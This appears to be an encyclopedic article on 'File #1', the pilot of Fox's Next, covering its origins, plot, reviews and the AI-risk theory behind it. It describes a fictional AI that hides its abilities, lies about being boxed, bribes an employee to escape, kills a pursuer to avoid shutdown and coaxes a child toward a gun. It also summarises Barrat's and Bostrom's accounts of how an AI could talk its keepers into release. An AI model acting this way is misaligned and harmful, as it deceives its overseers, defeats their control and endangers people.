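# "File #1", the pilot of Fox's Next (2020)

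## How Manny Coto came to write a series about a rogue AI

"File #1" is the pilot of *Next*, a ten-part thriller that the American network Fox began broadcasting on 6 October 2020 and styled *neXt* in its publicity. John Slattery plays Paul LeBlanc, a technology founder whose former company has built a dangerous AI called neXt, and Fernanda Andrade plays Shea Salazar, the FBI agent who hunts it with him. Manny Coto (1961–2023) created the series, wrote the pilot and served as showrunner. He had spent years on the counter-terrorism serial *24*, for which he shared an Emmy in 2006, and had also run the last season of *Star Trek: Enterprise* and worked on *Dexter*. John Requa and Glenn Ficarra, who had directed for the family drama *This Is Us*, directed the pilot.

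### The Alexa and the books

Coto gave nearly every interviewer the same account of the idea's origin. At a January 2020 press event covered by Assignment X (2020), he recalled being very tired one morning when his son woke him. The boy said that his Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's household speakers, had started talking to him at 3 a.m. for no reason. Looper's *Writer/Producer Manny Coto Talks neXt, End Of Dexter, Star Trek, 24* has the longest version. In it, the son, who is about nine, is the one who looks tired, and he cannot remember what the device said. It happens again during a sleepover, when Coto goes in at 3 a.m. to quiet a room of shouting children and they blame the Alexa. Coto said this might have been an excuse. In TheWrap's *‘Next’*, he also wondered whether the family had set an alarm by accident, but he never found out.

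The idea for the series came from a child's report of something that may not have happened, and Coto did not claim that it had. It reminded him of the ghost story in which a parent hears a child talking behind a bedroom door, opens it and finds nobody else there. He said in CinemaBlend's *Fox's Next Creator On Evil Alexa* that thrillers about technology were common, but he had not seen one with that scene, and it made him want to write the script.

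Coto's story changed little between July 2019, when he told it on camera in TVLine's *Fox's NEXT*, and the premiere fifteen months later. These interviews were all promotional, though, and one, a podcast interview, came close to advertising, since Vice's *‘neXT’ Is a New Show About Killer AI Rooted In Real-World Technology* (2020) introduces it as "presented by FOX".

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, supplied the other half of the idea. Musk had been warning publicly about AI since 2014, and one of his warnings opens the episode. Coto told Assignment X that he came across Musk's remarks, wondered what they were about and "read his book". Musk had written no such book. The book behind his warnings was *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Coto called it the first real research he read. Coto also praised James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013).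 Musk may have led him to that one too, since according to a bookseller's listing, Musk named it among five books everyone should read about the future. Coto also named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been writing online about the danger for years, and at various times mentioned Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking.

Coto described these authors as real scientists, as opposed to science-fiction writers. That isn't quite accurate, since Bostrom is a philosopher and Barrat makes documentary films. But Coto was struck that they seriously argued this could happen and gave reasons.

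### The theory he took from them

Bostrom had set out much of the reasoning more than ten years before his book. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Social skills are relevant to *Next* because its villain works largely by persuasion.

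The usual explanation of how present machines could reach that point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. The very fast rise in intelligence that might follow is called an intelligence explosion, a phrase from the English statistician I. J. Good. Coto explained the idea to Looper by imagining an AI that is only as clever as a chipmunk but can rewrite its own code. If a rewrite raises its IQ by 20 per cent, it becomes that much better at rewriting code, so it does it again, and in theory it ends up a thousand times smarter than people. Barrat opens his book with a similar machine, which its makers call the Busy Child. Each rewrite takes minutes and improves it by 3 per cent.

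The gains compound like interest. If every rewrite multiplies ability by 1.2, ability passes a thousand times its starting level at the 38th rewrite. At 3 per cent per rewrite, it takes 234. Barrat's machine becomes a thousand times more intelligent than any human in two days, and if it starts those two days at human level, each rewrite can take about twelve minutes. These calculations assume that the percentage holds steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth slows. Neither writer had evidence for his figure, and both numbers are illustrative. IQ is also an awkward unit here, because a score ranks a person against other people, and it is not clear what multiplying it by a thousand would mean.

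When the Busy Child's makers see the explosion coming, they take the obvious precaution of keeping it in a box, a computer system with no internet connection. Barrat then describes how an AI might escape. It might promise its keepers wealth or longer lives, frighten them by suggesting that a rival nation is building its own AI, or hide a copy of its code inside useful software. In each case, the people are the weak point. Bostrom had already suggested that a superintelligence able to communicate only by text might talk its handlers into releasing it. He cited "preliminary experimental evidence" from a 2002 role-playing game in which Yudkowsky typed the part of the AI and tried to persuade another person to let it out. The game is weak evidence for a claim about superintelligence, but if one person can talk another into opening the box, the box is a poor safeguard.

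Barrat argues that an AI might try to leave because more computing power, money and ability would help with nearly any task, and because it couldn't complete any task if somebody switched it off. Things that help with almost any aim are called instrumental goals. An AI could pursue them simply to complete its task, without fearing death or liking power. It wouldn't need to hate anyone who got in its way either, just as people who plough up the burrows of field mice, in Barrat's example, have nothing against mice.

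An AI has a misaligned goal when it pursues something other than what its makers meant. Coto's favourite example was an order to make people happy. An AI might satisfy the wording of that order by putting everyone to sleep and pumping hormones into their brains.

In the best-known example, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In Primetimer's *NEXT Makes Paranoia Fun Again* (2020), Coto retold it as the story of a computer that runs a paperclip factory, becomes superintelligent, and converts the universe into paperclips because it is clever enough to stop people from turning it off. He called the scenario crazy there and outlandish elsewhere. Bostrom chose an arbitrary goal to show that a very intelligent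 machine need not have humanlike aims, so people can't count on its intelligence to give it sensible ones.

### An AI that plays dumb

Coto wanted to know how a rogue AI would look if it emerged now, with no androids or flying cars. He told Assignment X that he found his answer in something he had read, which said that an AI that became superintelligent by accident would first hide it and "play dumb" until it was too strong to fight. He told Primetimer that the theorists were almost unanimous about this.

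In Barrat's opening chapter, the AI has many tricks for getting out of the box. One is to pretend that it has slipped back into being an ordinary AI, in the hope that its puzzled makers will plug it into a network to run tests. Coto borrowed this trick for an AI that has already escaped. His neXt hides because the people who know about it will try to destroy it.

Much of the drama follows from that choice, because an AI in hiding cannot launch missiles and has to deal with its few pursuers quietly, by wrecking their careers and families. In *The Next level*, Pickard (2020) quotes Coto on how each attack could also be explained by a hacker or by "something that happened in your life". The AI would stir up existing troubles from its pursuers' pasts and benefit when they looked like cranks. Coto compared this with *The Exorcist*, in which the demon torments people with their own painful memories.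 He told Looper that the soul of the series was "The Monsters Are Due on Maple Street", a *Twilight Zone* episode in which aliens switch a few lights and cars on and off and leave the neighbours to attack one another. The nearest model for the AI's voice was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Coto said in Looper's *How They Really Created A.I. In neXt* that he had to steer his writers away from robot-speak, which they kept slipping into, because neXt mostly speaks when it is trying to coerce somebody and would do that better by sounding normal.

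Coto wanted the thriller to involve a manhunt, so he decided that neXt could not live everywhere at once in the cloud. It needed a particular kind of computer, which his characters could find and destroy. CinemaBlend's *Fox's Next* reported Slattery saying on a panel that for now neXt is the size of a microwave oven, and they could beat it to death with a shovel. This limit departs from Bostrom and Barrat, who both stress how easily an AI could copy itself.

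Coto insisted that neXt is neither evil nor self-aware. By self-awareness he meant consciousness, which he thought beside the point. (Barrat uses the word for an AI's knowledge of its own skills and weaknesses, and a program that rewrites itself would need something like that.) Coto's accounts of neXt's goal differ. In January 2020 he told Assignment X that its makers had programmed it to help people and that it had taken the instruction to a dangerous extreme. In the Looper interview, parts of which came out just before the premiere in Looper's *The Real-Life Inspiration Behind Fox's A.I. Drama neXt*, he said they had programmed it to get smarter. The first account describes a misaligned goal, as in the happiness example. In the second, self-improvement, which Barrat treats as a means, has become the end, and the AI never had a benevolent goal that could go wrong. Coto may have had both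 in mind, with self-improvement as the method and help as the aim, but he does not seem to have said so.

Coto was also inconsistent about how much of this was real. Geektown (2019) reported that Fox sold the series as "fact-based", and Coto assured Pickard that nothing in it was made up. But he told Syfy Wire that one element, the rogue AI, was fictional, though scientifically plausible. His answer to Assignment X seems the fairest. He said that people really can hack thermostats, light bulbs and the monitors that diabetics use, and that he had extrapolated from there to what a very intelligent program might do with them.

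### From spec script to premiere

Coto wrote the pilot on spec, without a commission, and expected no one to want it. Pickard notes, however, that he had an overall deal with 20th Century Fox Television, the studio that later produced *Next*, and that he wrote the script with its executives' approval between work on *American Horror Story*. By the time he sold it, he also had a 30-page outline of the whole season.

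Fox made a script commitment in November 2018. Dark Horizons' *FOX Plans AI, Ranger, Refugee & Western Series* described it as "with penalty", which in television usually means that the network owes a fee if it doesn't take the project further. Fox ordered the pilot in early February 2019, and Slattery joined in March. On 9 May, TVLine's *Prodigal Son, Deputy, Two More Dramas Earn Series Orders At Fox* (2019) reported that Fox had ordered a full series.

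Requa and Ficarra shot the pilot in Vancouver, the location Backstage listed for the production, although the series is set in Portland, Oregon. Coto would rather have filmed in Portland, where he had directed the horror film *Dr. Giggles*. He liked the city for its closeness to the technology industry and for its politics, which suited a character with a far-right past, but the production chose Vancouver for financial reasons. It moved to Chicago for the remaining nine episodes.

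Long before it aired, the pilot had its world premiere at San Diego Comic-Con in July 2019 (Moore, *Fox sci-fi thriller neXt unleashes world premiere at SDCC*). Fox showed it again on 5 October at New York Comic Con, where Requa said the directors had liked having a villain that was more like the devil, "hiding everywhere", than a man twisting his moustache (Urrutia, 2019, *AI Thriller 'neXt' Takes a Frightening Look at Modern Society's Relationship with Technology*).

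Accounts conflict on when filming of the later episodes ended. Pickard quotes Coto as saying January 2020. When an interviewer for Syfy Wire suggested that the pandemic had shut the production down in March, Coto did not correct him or her. Both versions conflict with what the studio and the actors' union said when a crew member tested positive for coronavirus. TheWrap's *Crew Member on Fox’s ‘NeXT’ Tests Positive for Coronavirus* reports both as saying that production in Chicago had finished the week before, and Fox News' *Crew member for Fox's 'neXt' tests positive for coronavirus* (2020) dates the news to 11 March. Coto also said in July that they had finished just before the pandemic, according to Weiss, in *NeXt creators compare Fox’s techno-thriller to The Exorcist and The Blob*. Filming therefore ended in the first week of March 2020, with the season complete, and Coto seems to have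 misremembered when he said January.

The pandemic did delay the series. Fox had planned to launch *Next* in the spring (in May, according to Assignment X), but moved it to the autumn, when the networks were short of new drama. In July it settled on 6 October.

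## What happens in "File #1"

The episode opens with Musk's warning on screen, which Surette's *Next Review* quotes as "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." Paul LeBlanc then lectures an audience about the Trinity test of 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. According to Bell's *Next Premiere Recap*, LeBlanc says that "a bunch of nerds in a bunker" knew the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, but went ahead anyway. He expects "maybe a dozen Trinities" in the next few years and says somebody will push the button each time.

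LeBlanc is thinking of AI, and he helped build the one that worries him. He founded the technology company Zava with his brother Ted (Jason Butler Harner) and worked there on a program meant to reach human-level AI. He came to fear it and tried to end the project. According to the Fox press release in FilmBook's *NEXT (2020)* (2020), Ted then threw him out of the company. Show Snob's *NEXT recap* (2020) places the lecture at the height of LeBlanc's career. The story then jumps ahead to when he has lost nearly everything, though he still believes the program is dead.

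### The death of Dr Weiss

Dr Weiss, a scientist played by John Billingsley, is on the run. He stops at a petrol station to buy a paper map, but the shop's security cameras and his own misbehaving phone frighten him. He throws the phone away and drives towards LeBlanc's home. At a junction, another car switches itself into self-driving mode, its driver loses control, and it ploughs into the side of Weiss's car at more than 100 miles an hour. Weiss survives and goes into intensive care. (Show Snob and TVLine's *NEXT On Fox* call him Richard, but an online episode guide has Bernard.)

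Shea Salazar, who leads an FBI cybercrime team, comes to the hospital because Weiss was her mentor and once saved her life. His daughter tells her about a videotape she found in his car. On it, Weiss explains that he found and photographed some suspicious code. Since then, his car and the glucose monitor he uses for his diabetes have been malfunctioning. He thinks something is hunting him. The tape also shows a sticky note with LeBlanc's address. By this point, Weiss's preference for old technology makes sense, since paper maps and videotapes can't be hacked remotely.

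LeBlanc is having a tense lunch with his estranged adult daughter, Abby (Elizabeth Cappuccino), when Salazar gets a note to him. LeBlanc has just pocketed Abby's fork for a DNA sample, and he notices two sinister men staring at him from outside. Later he meets Salazar, watches the tape and recognises the photographed code as his own. Back at the hospital, Weiss's life support shuts off and he dies.

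By then neXt has killed a man who had evidence of it, but nobody has seen it do anything. It looks as though a driver lost control of a car and some hospital equipment failed. This is the kind of attack that Coto described to Pickard, in which people can always find another explanation.

LeBlanc goes to Salazar's house and tells her about the program he "killed". He suspects that Zava was involved in Weiss's death, and he wants her to help him force his way into its headquarters. She is close to finishing a year-long child-trafficking investigation, but she goes with him. On the plane, CM (Michael Mosley), a hacker on her team, tells her there is no evidence of hacking on Weiss's devices. LeBlanc is unmoved because he thinks anything able to hack them would also have covered its tracks. He turns out to be right, but his argument is suspect because he would have found a trace of hacking just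 as convincing, so Salazar can't yet tell his theory from a delusion.

LeBlanc also explains what he thinks they are dealing with. Sokol notes in *Self-Aware A.I. Steals the Show* that he uses the term "recursive self-improvement". His account is much like the one Coto gave interviewers and ends in an intelligence explosion that leaves the program "1000 times smarter than when it first started". LeBlanc adds that such an AI would do anything to hide its existence, which would explain why it attacked Weiss.

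### Zava and the "Angel Lust" test

Zava has barred LeBlanc from its building, and Ted is unhappy to see him. But LeBlanc has brought an FBI agent and tells Ted that Weiss died after finding the code. Ted takes them down to a secret project area and shows them neXt, which the company has restarted.

The engineer who introduces neXt, played by Ali Ahn, is called Sarina in Fox's press release and Serena in Bell's recap. She calls neXt "the world's first true digital assistant". She says Iliza, Salazar's home voice assistant, is a fancy search engine by comparison, while neXt forms opinions and feelings as people do. Coto insisted that neXt was not conscious, so he might have attributed her claim about feelings to salesmanship. She also confirms LeBlanc's main fear, that neXt can rewrite its own code. But she says it is "in a box", with no access to the internet, and if that is true, it cannot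 have tampered with Weiss's car.

One employee looks nervous. Salazar takes down his name, Sean Akers (Chris Gauthier), and asks CM and his colleague Gina (Eve Harlow) to look into him. Gina and CM do not get on. CM has a criminal record and used to run the Dead Lizards, a hacker group with ties to white nationalists.

LeBlanc, meanwhile, wants to talk to neXt himself. neXt, voiced by Dann Fink, recognises him and says it hopes to connect to the internet soon so that it can learn more about the world and help people. LeBlanc doesn't trust it and sets a trap.

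LeBlanc enters two words, "Angel Lust", and claims that they will trigger a subroutine that erases neXt's source code. No such subroutine exists. He wants to see what neXt does when it thinks that obeying him will destroy it. An ordinary program would carry out the command. A superintelligence bent on preserving itself ought to resist, which would show everyone in the room that it disobeys orders to save itself. But neXt runs the command, and nothing happens.

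LeBlanc concludes that neXt has called his bluff, and the episode seems to intend this reading. An AI that rewrites its own code can presumably also read it, so neXt could have checked for the subroutine, found nothing and obeyed without any risk. A harmless program would also have obeyed, so LeBlanc has no evidence to show his brother.

The recaps disagree about the bluff. TVLine has the clearest account, and Bell also writes that the system contained no such command. In Show Snob's version, the command really should erase the source code, but neXt survives unharmed, so it would have had to disarm the command first. In Signal Horizon's *Next Episode 1 File #1 Review And Recap*, LeBlanc tells neXt to add the two words to its own code, on the theory that a self-aware program would refuse. Yet in the same recap LeBlanc admits that neXt called his bluff. He could hardly say that about a genuine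 command, so TVLine's version is probably right.

LeBlanc is trying to catch the machine disobeying. Signal Horizon likens the scene to a Turing test, but a Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. "Angel lust" is slang for an erection after death, and seems to be LeBlanc's joke about killing the machine.

Ted orders LeBlanc and Salazar to leave. LeBlanc then sees the two men from the restaurant again, but nobody else can see them. He has a panic attack and passes out. When he wakes, he tells Salazar that he has sporadic fatal insomnia, a disease that stops him from sleeping and makes him hallucinate. "Basically my brain is eating itself," he says. The two men were hallucinations, and he has about five months to live.

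The disease is real, as LeBlanc points out, but the script gets its genetics wrong. He took Abby's fork to find out whether she has the disease too, and he puts her risk at 50 per cent. Signal Horizon explains that this figure applies to fatal familial insomnia, the inherited form. A parent who carries the faulty gene has a one-in-two chance of passing it on to each child. LeBlanc has the sporadic form, which appears to occur by chance, so he has no reason to think that Abby is in danger or that her DNA would tell him anything.

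According to Show Snob, Salazar realises that LeBlanc was diagnosed at about the time he lost his place at Zava, and she decides that his illness made him imagine the murderous AI. She has put a major case on hold for a man who hallucinates. On her way out she meets Ted, who seems sincerely worried about his brother, but she refuses to tell him what is wrong.

neXt didn't cause any of this, but it benefits greatly, because the one person who understands it now has a medical condition that could make his judgment unreliable.

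### Out of the box

Salazar changes her mind because of ordinary police work. Her team finds that Akers lost everything and then suddenly received $200,000. She confronts him in the car park. He becomes distraught whenever he notices a camera, and he admits that the money came from neXt.

Akers was a gambler, deep in debt. Instructions began to appear on his computer telling him how to win, and he followed them and got out of debt. In return, neXt wanted a router to connect it to the internet. Akers installed one, and the others find it hidden inside one of the server boxes. LeBlanc guesses that neXt has escaped.

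This is one of the escapes that Barrat imagined, in which the AI offers its keepers money, although neXt needs only one keeper and a fairly modest sum. It could get out without breaking through any security once it found the employee who could least afford to say no. The weakest part of the scheme is that neXt picked winning bets with no outside connection, which neither Bell nor Show Snob explains.

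The confession also changes the meaning of the earlier scenes. To hijack the car and shut off the life support, neXt must already have been online, so Akers had installed the router before Weiss died. This means neXt was lying when it told LeBlanc that it hoped to connect to the internet soon, and was pretending to be the boxed-in assistant that Sarina believed she had.

Sarina now agrees that they should disable neXt and hope it has not copied itself elsewhere. Show Snob describes a plan to move it to an old terminal system where it could do no harm while they decide what to do. Ted says he must consult the board first.

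While they wait, neXt removes all the evidence in Salazar's trafficking case from her FBI office's computers, just as her team is about to act. She goes back to the server room and demands that neXt return the files. In Show Snob's account, she offers to stop the Zava team from wiping neXt if it gives the evidence back. Bell and TVLine mention only that she shouts at it. In every account neXt gives her nothing, and in TVLine's and Show Snob's it pretends not to know what she means. Bell adds that its servers rev up.

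TVLine describes neXt as wiping the hard drives, while Show Snob has it stealing the files. The difference matters to Salazar's bargain, because neXt can only return the evidence if it kept a copy. Either way, the attack punishes her for investigating and gives her superiors another reason to be angry, since her supervisor already disliked her chasing an AI. It also exposes neXt to her. Signal Horizon points out that she had taken LeBlanc's belief in neXt for a symptom of his disease, and after the attack she knows that the threat is real. If neXt was trying to stay hidden, it might have done better to leave her files alone, especially while the people at Zava were deciding whether to shut it down. But an outsider could still blame a human hacker, and in the next episode the FBI suspects CM, a convicted hacker on its premises.

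### Ethan and Iliza

Another story runs through the episode at Salazar's home. Her eight-year-old son, Ethan (Evan Whitten), is being bullied at school, and his parents don't know how to help. He spends much of his time with Iliza, which at first tells him harmless jokes but later starts holding proper conversations with him when his parents are out of the room. His father, Ty (Gerardo Celasco), overhears some of this and becomes suspicious, but Iliza covers its tracks. These scenes retell Coto's own family's story, including the father outside the door and the device that will not repeat what it said.

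Neither Ethan nor his parents know that he is talking to neXt. Salazar is away at Zava, arguing with the same AI that is befriending her son. Much as it did with Akers, neXt finds out what somebody badly wants, provides a little of it, and only then asks for something.

In the last scenes, Ty leaves Ethan alone to do his maths homework, and Iliza gives him the answers. It then offers to help him with the bullies, tells him it is his "friend" and gives him the code to the safe where his parents keep a handgun. According to Bell, the episode ends as Ethan writes down the instructions, while Show Snob says Iliza coaxes him into opening the safe.

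MEAWW's *'Next' Episode 2* (2020) recounts that in "File #2", Ethan does not do what neXt wanted and tells his mother about Iliza and the gun. She and LeBlanc then use him as bait, and he keeps neXt talking through the speaker while her team traces it to New Hampshire. By then neXt has burned its old servers at Zava and, LeBlanc thinks, compressed itself onto a single machine that is now missing from the building.

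## Reviews, ratings and cancellation

Reviews of *Next* were mixed, leaning slightly favourable. Rotten Tomatoes rates nine of 14 reviews of the season as favourable, or 64 per cent. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gives it 58 out of 100 from 15 reviews. The two figures are closer than they look because Rotten Tomatoes counts a mildly favourable review the same as an enthusiastic one. Rotten Tomatoes still showed 64 per cent in July 2026, and TV Guide still listed the Metacritic score as 58 that November.

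Both scores are for the whole season, but Fox had given critics only five of the ten episodes, and some reviewers wrote about the first one alone.

### The pilot by itself

Reviewers who judged "File #1" on its own mostly liked it. Paul Dailly of TV Fanatic, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, gave it 4 out of 5 and thought the series was "brimming with possibilities". Paul Simpson of Sci-Fi Bulletin gave it 8 out of 10, and Drew Koenig gave it 3.25 out of 5 in Tell-Tale TV's *neXt Review* (2020).

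Neither Simpson nor Koenig thought the pilot had much new to say about technology. Simpson could easily list its inspirations, but he hadn't seen them combined the way Coto had done it. Koenig was more doubtful. *Person of Interest*, a CBS drama about a surveillance AI, had covered the same worries for five seasons and ended four years earlier. He guessed that the pilot was only laying out the problem and that later episodes would explore it, so he was willing to watch another. He also liked Salazar for her scepticism and for having an ordinary home life, which he thought television seldom allowed women in her sort of job.

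Aaron Barnhart, who reviewed the pilot for Primetimer, thought it was great when he first saw it in January 2020. By the autumn he was less sure that anyone needed it. The country had become more paranoid, and an election campaign was under way amid news of internet trolls and AI-made mischief on Facebook. This reminded him of *24*, which premiered on Fox soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had an airliner blow up in its first episode.

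### Critics who had seen more

Critics who had watched several episodes were harsher and more divided than those who reviewed only the pilot. This is weak evidence that the series got worse, because the pilot-only reviews come from a few specialist sites, whose writers may be more forgiving of a science-fiction thriller than newspaper critics are. The A.V. Club's *Now's the perfect time to get on board with Next* gave the third episode an A-minus, and its reviewer thought the series had improved.

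The most common complaint was that *Next* was stale. One critic who had seen four episodes compared it with *Ghost in the Machine* and *Virtuosity*, two 1990s films about runaway technology, and found it bizarre that a warning about the future felt so dated. The same critic took LeBlanc's fatal illness and the family troubles as a sign that the technology wasn't interesting enough to carry the series. Surette gave it two out of five and listed its stock elements: the arrogant mogul with a deadly disease, the no-nonsense FBI agent, and the job that keeps her from her son. The Spool's *Thank u, "neXt," for bringing nothing new to the table* grouped it with *Monk*, *Castle* and the many other series in which an eccentric genius helps the police.

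Coto chose to set the outbreak in the present day, which addresses part of this criticism. He told Syfy Wire that he had insisted on staying as close to reality as possible, a fair reply to anyone who thought the subject was old. However, Surette and The Spool objected mainly to the police drama built around the AI, and a more realistic AI does not make the detective character any fresher.

Some critics who agreed that the idea was old didn't mind. An unsigned review on Soga TV, *'NEXT' puts another new spin on the threat of killer A.I*, appears to be a repost of Brian Lowry's for CNN. It traces the story back to 1970s films such as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *Demon Seed*, but the reviewer thought the fear behind them had become more acute. He found the five episodes he had seen promising, but warned that a series built like a chess match against a monster can easily go wrong.

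### A villain nobody can see

Surette's main objection was to neXt itself, which he found hard to fear because it was still only a concept. He cited the second episode's attempt to trace neXt through Ethan. The directors shot it like a tense hostage call, but the audience sees a boy chatting to a speaker. Surette thought *Person of Interest* had handled this better by giving its machine a personality and decisions that viewers could relate to. He also missed the philosophical discussion of AI that such series usually include.

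Other critics found the same invisibility frightening. The Soga TV reviewer was impressed that the show created tension with an enemy that stays out of sight. Matt Roush, in *Roush Review*, called the series "sleek and suspenseful" and likened the rising peril, as neXt goes after anyone who tries to find it, to that of *24*. The A.V. Club's reviewer thought the best thing about *Next* was a menace that could be anywhere. In the third episode, neXt sends out a false child-abduction alert about Ethan, and strangers at a roadside fruit stand turn on his father. It also impersonates a paralysed scientist who speaks through a computer, well enough to fool his colleagues. Surette found one moment in that episode so ridiculous that it was unintentionally funny.

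The fruit stand suggests a way round Surette's problem. Viewers can't see neXt, but they can see what it makes people do, and an angry crowd is easier to film than a program. "File #1" shows this best through Akers, who is terrified of every camera in the car park.

Verne Gay in Newsday (2020) thought neXt seemed like Dr. Evil, the villain of the *Austin Powers* films, and might hijack nuclear weapons and hold the world hostage at any moment. He pointed out that the AI Musk warned about did not have to be wicked. It would be dangerous because it would be remorselessly logical and complete a simple task whatever the consequences. Gay thought that kind of AI would have made a more chilling series.

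This is very close to the series Coto believed he had made. He told Primetimer that neXt was fulfilling a goal that people had given it "very, very innocently". At the January 2020 press event, which MediaVillage's *Fox at TCA* also covered, he had ruled out large-scale nuclear attacks. Like Gay, the Soga TV reviewer and Glen Weldon of NPR missed the point. Both described neXt as sentient, although Coto insisted that it had no consciousness. Since several critics misread the character in the same way, the script probably deserves some of the blame. Most viewers would see malice in "File #1", where neXt kills one man, bribes another and tells a child how to reach a gun, and where the engineer who introduces it says that it has feelings.

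Weldon's verdict, in KQED's *FOX's 'NeXt' is a Lighter, More Formulaic 'Black Mirror'*, fell between the two camps. After five episodes he was grateful for the fast plot, which he contrasted with the bloat of many Netflix series. He found *Next* unsettling when it dealt with people giving up their privacy for convenience, and agreeably cheesy when it went further. But he thought a paranoid thriller needed more room for paranoia. Minor characters died before they could get in anyone's way, and the FBI took LeBlanc seriously almost as soon as he raised the alarm. Coto had planned for that paranoia, and told reporters in January that nobody would believe his characters, but in the pilot Salazar decides that LeBlanc is delusional and changes her mind before the hour is over.

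Steve Greene of IndieWire was also lukewarm, with a B-minus, and found LeBlanc an interesting variation on the billionaires of popular culture.

### Slattery

Nearly all the critics liked John Slattery. Gay, who gave the series two stars out of four, saw in LeBlanc some of the vanity and wit of Roger Sterling, Slattery's advertising executive in *Mad Men*. Gay also enjoyed LeBlanc's reply to the claim that neXt would be like one of the family: "The crazy uncle in the basement with an ax." Surette thought LeBlanc was the only character with any depth. Roush admired the ironic detachment Slattery brought to pulp material, and Koenig thought he carried the pilot. Even the critic who compared *Next* with 1990s films thought the cast's charisma occasionally enlivened it.

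Weldon saw a drawback in Slattery's composure, which makes the audience feel that LeBlanc has things under control even when he is smashing phones and predicting the end of the human race. Critics who praised Slattery also tended to complain about the rest of the show. The summary on Rotten Tomatoes, for example, describes a convincing star in a formulaic procedural.

### The audience

"File #1" had 1.81 million viewers on the night it aired and a 0.3 rating among adults aged 18–49, meaning that about three in every thousand Americans of that age in homes with television were watching. The second episode, a week later, had 1.54 million viewers, 15 per cent fewer, and the same rating.

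Delayed viewing added about two-thirds to the same-night audience. *Why Fox and NBC Have Already Canceled 3 Shows This Season* (Maglio, 2020) put the average for the two episodes at 2.5 million viewers and a 0.43 rating with three days of delayed viewing. With seven days, the average was 2.8 million and 0.5, according to TheWrap's *'Filthy Rich,' 'Next' Canceled After 1 Season Each at Fox*. This was still a weak result for a new network drama. By Maglio's three-day figures, *Next* ranked 73rd on American television for total viewers and 92nd among those aged 18 to 49.

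### Why Fox cancelled it

Fox cancelled *Next* on 30 October 2020, along with the soap opera *Filthy Rich*. According to most reports, two episodes of *Next* had aired by then. White (2020), in Deadline, counted three, perhaps because Fox had put the third online in mid-October, well before broadcasting it.

The trade press gave several reasons for the cancellation. Variety, which broke the story, reported that rising production costs in the pandemic had "played a significant part", as quoted in TVLine's *Filthy Rich, NEXT Both Cancelled At Fox* (2020). TheWrap's unnamed source gave ratings as the main reason and the pandemic as a further factor, and said that the network had liked both series creatively. White blamed low ratings and uncertainty. CarterMatt's *Filthy Rich, NEXT canceled at Fox* speculated that the longer Fox put off a decision, the harder it would be to keep the actors under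 contract and available.

These explanations fit together fairly well. The pandemic cannot have made the first season much more expensive, since filming had finished in early March, but it would have raised the cost of a second. Other dramas faced the same increase, so costs alone don't explain why Fox cancelled *Next* and *Filthy Rich* on the same day. Ratings explain the choice, since a hit would have been worth the extra money and *Next* was far from one. *Filthy Rich* had only a slightly larger audience. The accounts that stress costs also rest on anonymous sources, and people close to a network may prefer to blame a pandemic than a failed launch.

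Maglio thought the cancellation looked even grimmer because Fox had so little to replace the series with. Production delays had left every broadcaster short of new programmes. Simpson had seen this as an advantage when he reviewed the pilot, since a series held back until the autumn would face less competition. Gay was less hopeful, writing that viewers stuck at home had found plenty to watch without the networks and that many now wanted something spectacular or nothing at all.

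Four weeks passed between the second episode on 13 October and the third on 10 November. The A.V. Club's reviewer attributed two of the three missed weeks to baseball's World Series and the other to election coverage. Fox announced the cancellation during this gap. The third episode drew 1.06 million viewers, almost a third fewer than before the break. The interruption, the news of the cancellation and the early online release could each account for some of the loss, but the figures don't separate their effects.

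### After the cancellation

Fox showed the remaining episodes, as it had promised. The audience stayed at around a million, with a low of 900,000 for the seventh episode on 15 December. Fox then showed the last three episodes over two nights, with the eighth on Monday 21 December and the final two the following night, when 980,000 people watched the finale.

Coto seems to have been thinking beyond the first season. He told Assignment X that the manhunt was the structure of that season, which suggests that a second might have taken a different form. Sci-Fi Bulletin's critic, reviewing the complete run, noticed hints of a continuation at the end but thought *Next* worked best as a single, largely self-contained story. It was the last series Coto created before he died of pancreatic cancer on 9 July 2023.

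Disney, which owned the studio that made *Next*, released the series on Disney+ in several countries outside the United States on 12 March 2021. Disney+ still listed it in Britain and Belgium in the summer of 2026. American viewers could buy episodes from Prime Video and Apple TV, according to a Rotten Tomatoes listing from May 2026.

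## How neXt's behaviour compares with AI-risk theory and with real AI systems

A viewer who followed AI-safety research posted a list online of the ideas the pilot had taken from that field. The list included the intelligence explosion, an escape from the box that the viewer found surprisingly realistic, and an AI that has nothing against people but finds them in its way, as people find ants. It also included the unilateralist's curse, though nobody in the episode uses the name. Bostrom and two colleagues gave that name to situations in which any one of several groups can take a risky step alone, so the least cautious group decides for everyone. LeBlanc describes a similar situation in his lecture about "a dozen Trinities". If each of twelve teams independently had a one-in-ten chance of pressing the button, the chance that at least one would press it would be 72 per cent.

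Coto had absorbed his reading, but an episode can include the right ideas and still get an AI's behaviour wrong. By late 2026, neXt could be compared with real AI systems.

### Rewriting itself

LeBlanc's speech on the plane follows an argument I. J. Good made in 1965, which *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. LeBlanc adds the figure "1000 times smarter".

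That number depends on the size of the later gains. If each round of rewriting makes neXt 10 per cent more capable, it passes 1,000 times its starting ability in round 73. If the first gain is 10 per cent but each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before (9 per cent, then 8.1), its ability levels off near 2.65 times the starting level. If each gain is instead 99 per cent of the one before, it levels off at about 17,000 times. After two rounds, these last two cases would differ only in the second gain, 9 per cent or 9.9 per cent, so LeBlanc could hardly have known which he was facing.

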